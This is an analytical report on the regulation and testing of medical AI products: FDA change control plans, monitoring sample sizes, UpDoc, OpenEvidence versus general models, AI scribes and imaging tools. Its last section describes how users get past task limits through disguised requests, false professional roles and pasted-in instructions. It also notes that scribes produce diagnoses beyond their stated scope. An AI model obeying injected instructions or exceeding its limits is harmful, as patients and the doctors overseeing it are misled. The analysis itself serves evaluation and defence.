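Changes made under the plan must stay within the device's intended use. The maker of a tool that marks suspicious regions for radiologists could plan to add support for a new scanner, but could not use the plan to let the software set aside exams without a radiologist reading them. Crowell & Moring advises makers to start the plan during product design, because they must submit it with the application for marketing authorisation.

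A good protocol requires comparing every new version with the one the FDA reviewed, because small losses could otherwise add up over successive updates, as they can along a chain of predicates. The protocol should also limit repeated attempts to pass the test. A version with a true sensitivity of 88% has about a one in five chance of scoring 90% or more on 138 cancers, so a maker that tests several versions and releases whichever passes may be releasing one that passed by chance.

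US law also limits how far such changes can spread to other products. Another company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not with one that the maker later modified under its plan.

### When another company supplies the model

A company that trains its own mammography software decides when to change it. When a company builds a product on a rented language model that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier controls the changes. It may replace the model, alter what it refuses to answer, or retire the version that the product maker tested.

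An update can raise a model's scores on its supplier's benchmarks while making a product that uses the model more dangerous. For example, a product might draft discharge summaries and check that each has a section headed "Allergies". After an update, the model might write clearer summaries but mention allergies in the paragraph on medicines, or leave out those that seem irrelevant to the operation.

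The maker can see that a new version gives worse advice about kidney patients, but because it knows little about the model's training, it may be unable to find out why or predict what else has changed.

Contracts can help. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an article from a health law firm, recommends terms on versions, notice of updates, audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed version of the model. This only postpones the problem, because when the supplier retires that version, the maker has to validate a replacement on the supplier's timetable or stop offering the product. A maker can avoid this by running a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are available to download, because nobody else can change its copy. The maker still may not know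 what the model's training data contained.

A maker can also test for unannounced changes to the model. In October 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a fixed performance test every night would be enough. This is cheap if software does the grading, and it should quickly reveal a large change in behaviour. The maker first has to measure how much the scores vary from night to night when the model hasn't changed. A stable score is evidence only about the kinds of request in the test.

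The FDA has not decided how tightly to control such changes. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering options ranging from having the manufacturer record the change in its quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation would be possible only if the supplier gave enough notice or kept the old version running.

Change control plans also fit these products poorly. Hall Render notes that makers may find it difficult to specify changes to generative products in advance, and nobody can describe a model that the supplier has not yet built. A plan could instead specify the tests that any replacement must pass. Innolitics compares this to writing software tests before the code, with the FDA approving the tests. This approach seems workable for a product with a narrow task, but for a broad one, the safety of every future version would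 depend on tests that cover only a small share of possible requests.

### How many outputs reviewers have to check

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear in real use, so makers of generative products also need doctors to review a random sample of real outputs. Suppose a product made serious errors in 1% of outputs before release, and the maker wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of outputs is about

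n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

= (1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.84 × 0.14)² / 0.01², or about 800.

Among 800 outputs, the maker would expect 8 serious errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If it acts when it finds 13 or more, it will detect the rise about 81% of the time. The chance of a false alarm is about 6%, slightly above the target, because errors come in whole numbers.

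| Rise in the rate of serious errors | Outputs to review | Doctors' time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 240 | 20 hours |
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 67 hours |
| 1% to 1.5% | 2,800 | 235 hours |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 670 hours |

These figures assume that the reviewers notice every serious error and that the outputs are independent, so ten replies from one conversation do not count as ten independent outputs. Reviewers should not depend on the maker, since deciding whether an error is serious involves judgement. A maker that repeats the 800-output check every month has about an even chance of at least one false alarm a year. An alarm should therefore usually lead first to a larger review, unless the errors are dangerous enough to justify suspending the product at once.

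The sample works well for an error spread evenly over all requests. Suppose instead that an update makes the product wrong half the time about one rare condition, which accounts for 1 in 1,000 outputs, and changes nothing else. The overall rate of serious errors rises only from 1% to about 1.05%. A random sample of 800 outputs has a 45% chance of containing none about the condition. Reviewers would have to check about 260,000 outputs to detect the rise in the overall rate.

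Sampling by condition is much more efficient. If reviewers checked five outputs about that condition and acted on two or more serious errors, they would catch the failure about 81% of the time. They could do the same for 1,000 conditions with 5,000 reviews and expect only about one false alarm. But someone has to draw up the list of conditions, and the failure may affect a group that isn't on it, such as patients who have the condition and also take a certain drug. Sampling by condition also works only for drastic failures. To detect a rise in the serious error rate from 1% to 2% within one condition, reviewers would still need 800 outputs about it, and the product would have to generate 800,000 outputs to yield that many.

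A narrow tool can also fail in a small subgroup, such as women with a rare type of implant, but its maker has fewer subgroups to consider and can exclude some of them in the statement of intended use.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Under the agency's outline, makers would repeat their benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real use, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, but Hall Render notes that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

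Innolitics makes the fullest case for trading pre-release studies for monitoring after release, which it proposed to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring covers the current version and the people who use it, so it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its argument is persuasive for general-purpose models because a test can cover so few of the possible requests.

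Innolitics also says that any serious manufacturer would monitor its product anyway. This weakens the case for the exchange, because the FDA would be giving up evidence in return for monitoring that manufacturers would mostly do regardless. The agency would gain only if the exchange made the monitoring stricter, gave the agency access to the results, or required monitoring from companies that would otherwise do little.

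The main objection to relying on monitoring after release is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a product gives 100,000 answers a month, and its maker believes that 1% contain serious errors when the true rate is 2%. A monthly review of 800 answers would take 1.25 months on average to detect this, and by then patients would have received about 1,250 more serious errors than expected. The maker could have reviewed 800 answers in a shadow deployment before release, at the same cost and without exposing anyone. Monitoring is better only at finding what a shadow deployment cannot show, such as how users respond to the answers.

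Reports of harm are also an unreliable way to find problems. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of their device problems to the FDA. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that devices may have caused, but bad advice is harder to recognise as a cause than a broken pump. A patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect the advice with a later illness. This is a reason to review random samples instead of waiting for complaints.

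Regulators can also be slow to act on bad results. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, on condition that its maker complete another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The agency has little experience with approving devices in exchange for later evidence. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed remaining questions about effectiveness in premarket approval and De Novo decisions to be settled with data collected after release, but says the device centre has been reluctant to use this option.

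Commenters disagree about what companies should have to do in return for market access. In its response to the 2026 paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to match post-release controls to each device's risk and to avoid abrupt jumps between categories. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the telehealth lobby group ATA Action supports change control plans and, like hospitals and doctors' groups, wants manufacturers to be accountable for their products.

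The same split appeared in earlier consultations. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the FDA's advisory committee met in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency already had sufficient powers before and after release, whereas the American College of Radiology wanted updated regulatory pathways. The consumer group Public Citizen urged the FDA to require robust monitoring and notices to users. The agency's 2025 request about real-world performance drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that patients called for stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules rather than add requirements. Patients would gain very little if the FDA relaxed its requirements before release in exchange for monitoring that was only voluntary.

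Manufacturers and hospitals would also have to share the work of monitoring. A manufacturer can compare results from many hospitals, but the hospitals hold the records of what happened to each patient. If they do not pass on later diagnoses, the manufacturer can monitor its product's inputs and outputs but cannot tell how many patients the product harmed. According to Arnold & Porter's summary of its paper, the FDA asks how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions and professional societies.

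The exchange seems reasonable where errors do limited harm and are common enough for a sample to reveal them. For example, a product that explains test results might start with a few clinics and lose its authorisation if its maker did not deliver the promised reviews. The case is much weaker for rare, severe errors, because finding them takes as large a sample after release as before.

### Confidential files on underlying models

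Monitoring would be easier to plan if regulators knew more about the underlying models. The FDA's proposed confidential files would come under its existing master file programme, which covers components that other companies use in their devices. A company building a medical product on a model would ask the model's developer for permission to refer to its file, and FDA reviewers would read the file when assessing the company's application.

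The product maker does not have to see the contents. Hall Render lists supported uses, results for different groups of patients, safeguards and the availability of audit logs, as well as known failures and commitments to announce updates. Developers would not need to send the same material with every customer's application, and reviewers could treat products built on the same model more consistently.

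The file would solve only part of the maker's problem. A reviewer might learn from the file that the model often misreads drug doses written in an unusual format, but the maker, who could add a safeguard, might remain unaware. The file could also go out of date with the next version of the model, so the commitment to give notice of updates may be the file's most useful part.

Developers have several plausible reasons not to file. Medical products probably bring in only a small part of a large developer's revenue. A written list of known failures could become evidence in a lawsuit, and details of training data are sensitive when authors and publishers are suing over copyright. Promising to announce updates in advance might slow releases. Some developers also offer their own health products, so a file could help their competitors.

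Customers could give model developers an incentive that the FDA cannot. Innolitics suggests that developers could use such disclosure to stand out from rivals, since product makers have good reason to prefer a model that is easier to get through review. This would work only if medical customers were valuable enough to compete for and could realistically switch models. If the best model for a task had no file, many makers would probably still choose it and try to make up for the missing information with their own tests.

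## Judging products that fall between the two categories

Many medical products combine a general-purpose model with some of the limits of a narrow tool. A company may use a language model as the interface to a fixed calculation, have it answer from a library of medical texts, or confine it to writing notes. One part of such a product may be easy to test and another very hard, so classifying the whole product as narrow or general is not enough to decide what evidence it needs.

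### UpDoc, a conversation in front of a dosing calculator

UpDoc adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. Six months later its maker, UpDoc (2026), announced it as the first software device to use large language models that communicate with patients. It works roughly like this:

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan in a web portal. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rules for changing the dose.
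2. At home, the patient reports glucose readings, insulin taken, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice.
3. The software applies the clinician's rules to the recorded values and calculates the next dose.
4. The app gives the patient the dose. If the plan calls for it, the app also tells the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention.

Suppose a plan adds 2 units of insulin whenever the average of three fasting readings is above 130 mg/dL. Every patient on that plan with readings of 150, 155 and 160 gets 2 more units. Software of this kind is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output.

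The FDA's clearance file (2025) describes further safeguards. By default, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The table compares the evidence in that file and in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* with what a buyer would want to know about the conversation.

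| Evidence | Public entry | Relevance to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the predicate | d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator with the same intended use | Little, because d-Nav patients enter data by keypad |
| Clinical studies | "Not applicable" | None |
| Usability tests | Patients and clinicians completed all critical tasks safely | Some, but with no number of participants and no rate of wrongly recorded answers |
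| Software tests | Acceptable documentation of tests across expected uses | Possibly some, but with no published results |
| Change control plan | Every later version must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic" | None, because this requirement covers only the calculation |

This is good evidence that the calculation is correct. Engineers can test every rule and boundary value, and they don't need a clinical trial to show that the software adds 2 units when the plan requires it. The plan might still be poor for a particular patient, but the clinician is responsible for that, as they would be with a paper plan.

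### What could go wrong in the conversation

The consultancy Innolitics argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the main danger is now that the software will miss or misread facts in what the patient says, rather than invent an insulin dose. A patient might say, "It was 215 this morning, but I'd already had some juice." If the software records 215 as a fasting reading, the rules may correctly calculate a higher dose from a wrong fact. If another patient mentions feeling "a bit shaky last night, probably nothing" and the software records no symptom, it will not lock.

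The 20% limit makes a single error less dangerous, but a repeated error could still do harm. If the software regularly recorded after-breakfast readings as fasting readings, four increases of 20% would double the dose. A clinician can allow an increase every three days, so the dose could double within ten days unless the maximum dose or a low reading stopped it.

Patients can catch some of these errors because, according to the FDA's file, the app shows them their recorded glucose readings and insulin doses. The file lists symptom history only among the outputs for clinicians, so patients may be less likely to notice a missing symptom.

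A direct test would use recorded conversations with a wide range of patients, including some who correct themselves, speak with a strong accent or answer a different question from the one asked. People would write down the correct values for each conversation, and testers would count how often the software recorded something else. Even a low error rate might leave a substantial risk, because patients use the product so often. If the software made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, about three in ten patients who used it daily would experience at least one such error in a year. To show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 conversations without a serious error.

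The FDA may have seen a test like this in the confidential part of the application. Its public documents never mention a language model, which may be why the Congressional Research Service knew of no authorised generative device as of June 2026. According to Innolitics, the documents also contain no model name, version or instructions. Innolitics was unsure at the time whether the June announcement referred to the December clearance, but *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, connects the two.

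#### The trial behind the product

UpDoc's announcement also cites a "landmark clinical trial" by the company's founders. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 32 adults at four Stanford clinics to usual care or to software on an Amazon smart speaker. After eight weeks, 81% of the software group had reached their target glucose level, compared with 25% of the usual-care group.

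The difference is large, probably because the software adjusted each patient's dose an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times under usual care. The trial is therefore decent evidence for frequent adjustment under a clinician's plan, but not evidence about a language model, because Nayak and colleagues describe their software as rules-based and deterministic. The trial ended in 2022, and *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that UpDoc was founded three months later. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with 16 people using the software, the true rate over eight weeks could be as high as about 17%.

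The company also markets more than the FDA cleared. Its announcement describes a platform that helps arrange laboratory tests and coordinates care, while the clearance covers insulin instructions for one disease. UpDoc (2026) has since announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, chose it to lead development of an autonomous clinical system. The evidence for the insulin calculator would not apply to such a system, because the calculator's safety comes from its fixed rules, not the conversation.

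### Is a specialist label evidence of anything?

Two popular products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, answer clinical questions in free text, with no fixed calculation behind the conversation. Their makers promote them as more reliable than general chatbots because they draw on medical literature or expert summaries. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

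In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing these two products with three general models. They used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 conversations from HealthBench and 100 real questions that NYU physicians had asked an internal version of GPT. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the real questions without knowing which product had written each one. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results.

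| Product | MedQA | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | Upper tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | Upper tier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | Upper tier |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | Lower tier |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | Lower tier |

On the real questions, the specialist products did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results. The MedQA results are less damaging to the specialist products than the ranking suggests, because Claude answered only three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence, and the margin of error is almost 3 percentage points either way.

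#### The makers' replies

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, said that the general models had the test questions and answers in their training data, while his company had chosen not to train on them (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). This objection is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench, which are public, but it does not explain the result on NYU's unpublished questions.

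Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the NYU team had asked for access to OpenEvidence to power a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Oermann replied that the authors had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Palmer that HealthBench uses language models as graders, and that these tend to give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. The criticism of the sample is fair, because the researchers used only 100 questions from one institution and published only examples of them.

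#### Two studies with the opposite result

Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points above its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points below its loss rate.

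OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid the roughly 1.2% who completed it. The researchers set their analysis in advance and hid the products' names. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by less. Answer length may explain part of the result, because every product did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer 83% of the time.

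Feng and colleagues also had language models judge the same pairs. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which supports Bonis's objection. But the AI judges, like the physicians, generally rated OpenEvidence best, so biased grading alone probably does not explain the NYU result.

The choice of questions may matter more. NYU's doctors had typed their questions into a general model, and Oermann told Palmer that these were short and that the questions from OpenEvidence were far longer. Each study used questions that doctors had written for one kind of product, and that kind did better.

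*First, do NOHARM* provides a more independent comparison. Its benchmark uses questions that doctors had sent to specialists at an academic hospital, and specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Four clinical products, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate, gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for 20 general models. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

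More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models and made the clinical products worse, but the clinical products still did better as a group. The companies chose whether to give the researchers automated access, so the four products may not be typical of the market.

The specialist label was therefore associated with worse results in one study and better results in two. The label alone is very weak evidence, because a company can call a product clinical without testing it. Palmer notes that the FDA does not regulate these tools. The relevant evidence is a test that used questions like those a hospital's own doctors ask. None of the three studies measured patients' health.

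Citations are not enough to judge a product by either. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 references from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated. This is an advantage over a model that invents papers. But they did not test whether the references supported the answers, and a real paper on the wrong group of patients can mislead a doctor as much as an invented one.

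### Note-taking assistants that suggest diagnoses

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. If a patient says that his chest hurts when he lifts his arm, the draft should include that. If the scribe adds "probably muscular", it is also making a diagnosis.

The input and the user are the same as before, but the output is now harder to check. A doctor can compare a note with the conversation she has just had, but to check "probably muscular" she has to consider the other causes of chest pain. She may also be less inclined to look for heart disease once the muscular explanation is in the record.

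Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does not treat an AI scribe that only transcribes and translates as a medical device, according to GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*. A scribe becomes a device if it generates a diagnosis or treatment recommendation that the practitioner did not explicitly state. The TGA also counts suggesting investigations and triaging patients as signs that a scribe is a device.

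Some products seem to do more than their makers say. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* reports that developers told the TGA their scribes only summarise notes, while users said the scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments. A year of talks with companies followed. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the regulator is now moving to enforcement against scribes that operate as devices without approval. However, Heidi Health and the maker of i-scribe told Information Age that their products did not meet the definition of a device.

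According to slides from the TGA (2026), the manufacturer's intended purpose is critical to whether software is a medical device. This criterion is awkward to apply to a scribe built on a language model, because the model can write a diagnosis that the manufacturer never intended. Buyers should therefore check the notes the scribe produces. Reviewers could compare a random sample with recordings of the consultations and count omitted facts, invented facts, and conclusions that the doctor never voiced. If the manufacturer wants to keep these conclusions as a feature, it also needs to test their diagnostic accuracy and study whether doctors reject the wrong ones.

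### Imaging software that reports many findings

A conventional imaging tool checks a scan for one condition, such as a blocked artery. A company can now train one large model to report dozens of findings from the same scan, or to draft the whole radiology report. MarketScale's *FDA clears UpDoc's LLM diabetes app, grants Aidoc breakthrough status* (2026) reports that Aidoc, a maker of radiology software, has obtained breakthrough status for AI-drafted reports. This status gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it does not authorise the product for sale.

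Here too, the input and the user stay the same while the output grows. If the output is a fixed list, each item can have its own reference standard, sensitivity and specificity. The false alarms add up, however. Suppose a model checks for 30 conditions with a specificity of 95% for each, and the errors are independent. The chance that a normal scan has at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79, or 79%.

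To keep that chance at 5%, the model would need a specificity of about 99.8% for each condition. A maker that quotes only the average specificity for single findings would hide most of this problem from the radiologist who has to dismiss the false alarms.

The test also needs many more cases. With about 138 positive cases for each condition, as in the mammography example, 30 conditions would require about 4,100 positive cases. Finding 138 cases of a condition that appears in 1 of every 1,000 scans would take about 138,000 consecutive scans, unless the testers enriched the sample with known positive cases. If the maker retrained the model to detect one condition better, it would also have to repeat the test for all 30, because a change to a shared model can affect every output.

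Drafted reports are harder still, because they are free text and much of their content says that a finding is absent. To check the sentence "no sign of a collapsed lung", a radiologist has to search the lungs, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. A study should therefore include drafts with planted omissions as well as planted false findings, and measure how many errors of each kind radiologists correct at their normal reading speed.

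### Chatbots that read scans and sort symptoms

A patient can ask a general chatbot the same medical question that a narrow tool answers, but the chatbot's input is much less controlled. IDx-DR accepts only photographs that trained staff take with one camera model. A chatbot may receive a phone picture of a computer screen, without the patient's age or earlier scans. A CT scan can contain hundreds of images, and the patient may upload only one. If a tumour is visible on 10 of 300 images, a randomly chosen image has about a 3% chance of showing it, so the chatbot could describe the uploaded image correctly and still falsely reassure the patient about the scan.

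A radiology tool might mark a region of an image, but a chatbot can also name a disease, estimate how long the patient has to live and recommend a treatment. The chatbot's user is a patient, and no expert checks the answer before the patient acts on it. Testing accuracy on a set of well-chosen radiology images would therefore cover only a small part of this use.

When a product assesses symptoms, it relies on the patient's own description, and the danger is that it tells them to wait when they should go to hospital. The measured rate of this error depends heavily on the format of the question and answer, so a product's results in its best format should count only if the interface requires that format. Users may also fail to use a correct answer, as many did in the Oxford trial.

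A maker that deliberately offers these functions should test them as it would test an unsupervised tool, with ordinary users and the images or descriptions they supply. A maker that doesn't intend to offer them should at least test how the product responds when someone uploads a scan. Some ChatGPT users can already connect their medical records, so such requests are easy to foresee.

### Five questions to ask about a product

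The following questions sort these products better than the words "clinical" or "general-purpose". They work best when asked about each function separately.

1. **Are the outputs a fixed set?** If they are, testers can count the errors for each output.
2. **Are the inputs bounded?** A tester can draw a fair sample of mammograms from listed machines, but not of everything a patient might say.
3. **Can the checker verify the output in the time available?** The checker needs the relevant knowledge, access to the original data and enough time.
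4. **Can users change the task?** Evidence on one task says little about another.
5. **Who controls updates?** Test results apply to a particular version, and its maker may not be able to keep it.

| Product | Fixed outputs? | Bounded inputs? | Can the checker verify in time? | Can users change the task? | Who controls updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDoc's dosing rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, the clinician sets the plan beforehand | No | UpDoc, under its approved plan |
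| UpDoc's conversation | Recorded values, yes; wording unknown | No | Numbers, yes; missed symptoms, less easily | Not publicly known | UpDoc and any model supplier |
| OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | No | No | A single dose, yes; a long answer, rarely | Yes, across medicine | The maker and any model supplier |
| Scribe that only transcribes | No | Partly, one consultation at a time | Mostly, from memory or a recording | Little | The maker and any model supplier |
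| Scribe that suggests diagnoses | No | Partly | Only by working through the diagnosis | Little | The maker and any model supplier |
| Imaging model with a fixed list | Yes | Yes | Marked findings, yes; missed ones, no | No | The maker |
| AI-drafted radiology report | No | Yes | Only by reading the whole scan | No | The maker and any model supplier |
| General chatbot with a scan or symptoms | No | No | No, if the user is a patient | Yes | The model's developer |

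The answers then determine the tests.

| Question | Tests if the answer is favourable | Tests if it is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs? | Sensitivity and specificity for each output | Expert review of a random sample, with serious errors and omissions counted separately |
| Bounded inputs? | A sample from the intended patients and equipment | Added tests with incomplete, unclear and unusual inputs, and a separate error bound for each important kind |
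| Checkable in time? | A study with planted errors at normal working speed | Evidence that the output is safe without a checker, as for IDx-DR |
| Task fixed? | Tests of that task, plus attempts to break the limit | Separate evidence for each likely task |
| Updates under the maker's control? | The full test again for each changed version | The same test, plus notice from the supplier, frequent automatic checks and a fallback |

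The answers should not go into a total score, because one bad answer can outweigh several good ones. The imaging model with a fixed list does well on four questions, but if radiologists take a blank result as reassurance, they will miss what the model misses.

The question about checking is the easiest to answer too generously. Nadler told Palmer that doctors begin by asking OpenEvidence questions they can already answer, use the results to judge how far to trust it, and then branch out. This is a sensible first step but a weak test. After ten correct answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, and the questions doctors can already answer are probably easier than the ones they need help with.

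Even judging how easy an answer is to check is difficult. Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers was easier to verify, and the physicians agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict. In the randomised part of *First, do NOHARM*, doctors who used GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI but often left out its good recommendations, so a checker can fail by rejecting correct advice as well as by accepting errors.

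OpenEvidence had no version number when Feng and colleagues tested it, so they could only record that they had used the version available on 15 June 2026. A hospital that buys the product in December cannot tell how much of the result still applies, because the product may have been updated since the test.

### Does restricting a general model to one task work?

The obvious remedy is to limit a general-purpose model to one task. How well this works depends on where the limit is.

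The weakest kind of limit is an instruction to the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 did not reliably follow an instruction to disregard the physician's diagnoses when it wrote its own list, even though nobody was trying to defeat the instruction. People who do try can disguise a request, claim a professional role or paste in text containing new instructions, and developers have not found wording that reliably prevents this. Doctors using the Australian scribes reported receiving diagnoses they had not necessarily asked for, which suggests that limits can also fail without any effort from the user.

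A company can add a filter that blocks requests or answers outside the product's task. Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests a month, of which 5% are out of scope. A filter that stops 99% of those still lets 50 through, and if it also wrongly blocks 1% of proper requests, 950 legitimate questions go unanswered. Such a filter may be good enough for a product that explains clinic letters, but not for one where any of the 50 could be a question about an overdose. The error rates will also change when users learn new ways around the filter, so the maker has to keep testing it.

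Restricting the sources of the answers seems to work fairly well, at least according to a test that Wolters Kluwer designed and ran on its own product, UpToDate Expert AI. The company checked 15,681 claims in the product's answers to 1,066 questions and found that 3.9% might have come from the model's general knowledge instead of UpToDate's text. The test wrongly flags between 1% and 4% of claims, so the true rate could be close to zero. But the answers averaged about 15 claims each, which is a lot for a busy doctor to verify. Even an answer drawn entirely from approved text can apply the wrong passage to the patient.

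The strongest limits are outside the model. In UpDoc, ordinary software calculates the dose from the clinician's rules, so the conversation should not be able to produce a dose the rules do not allow, however a patient phrases a request. Engineers can test this limit as they would any other program. However, the product can do only what someone has written rules for, and most of what doctors ask OpenEvidence could not be reduced to such rules.

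Even a limit that always keeps the model on its task doesn't prevent errors within that task. A product that writes only discharge summaries can still leave out an allergy, and UpDoc's rules can still receive a wrong glucose reading. A maker that restricts a general model should therefore report how often attempts to leave the task succeed, how often the product refuses proper requests, and how often it makes serious errors within the task. If the only limit is an instruction, a buyer should assume that some users will get past it, and should ask for evidence on the tasks those users are likely to try.
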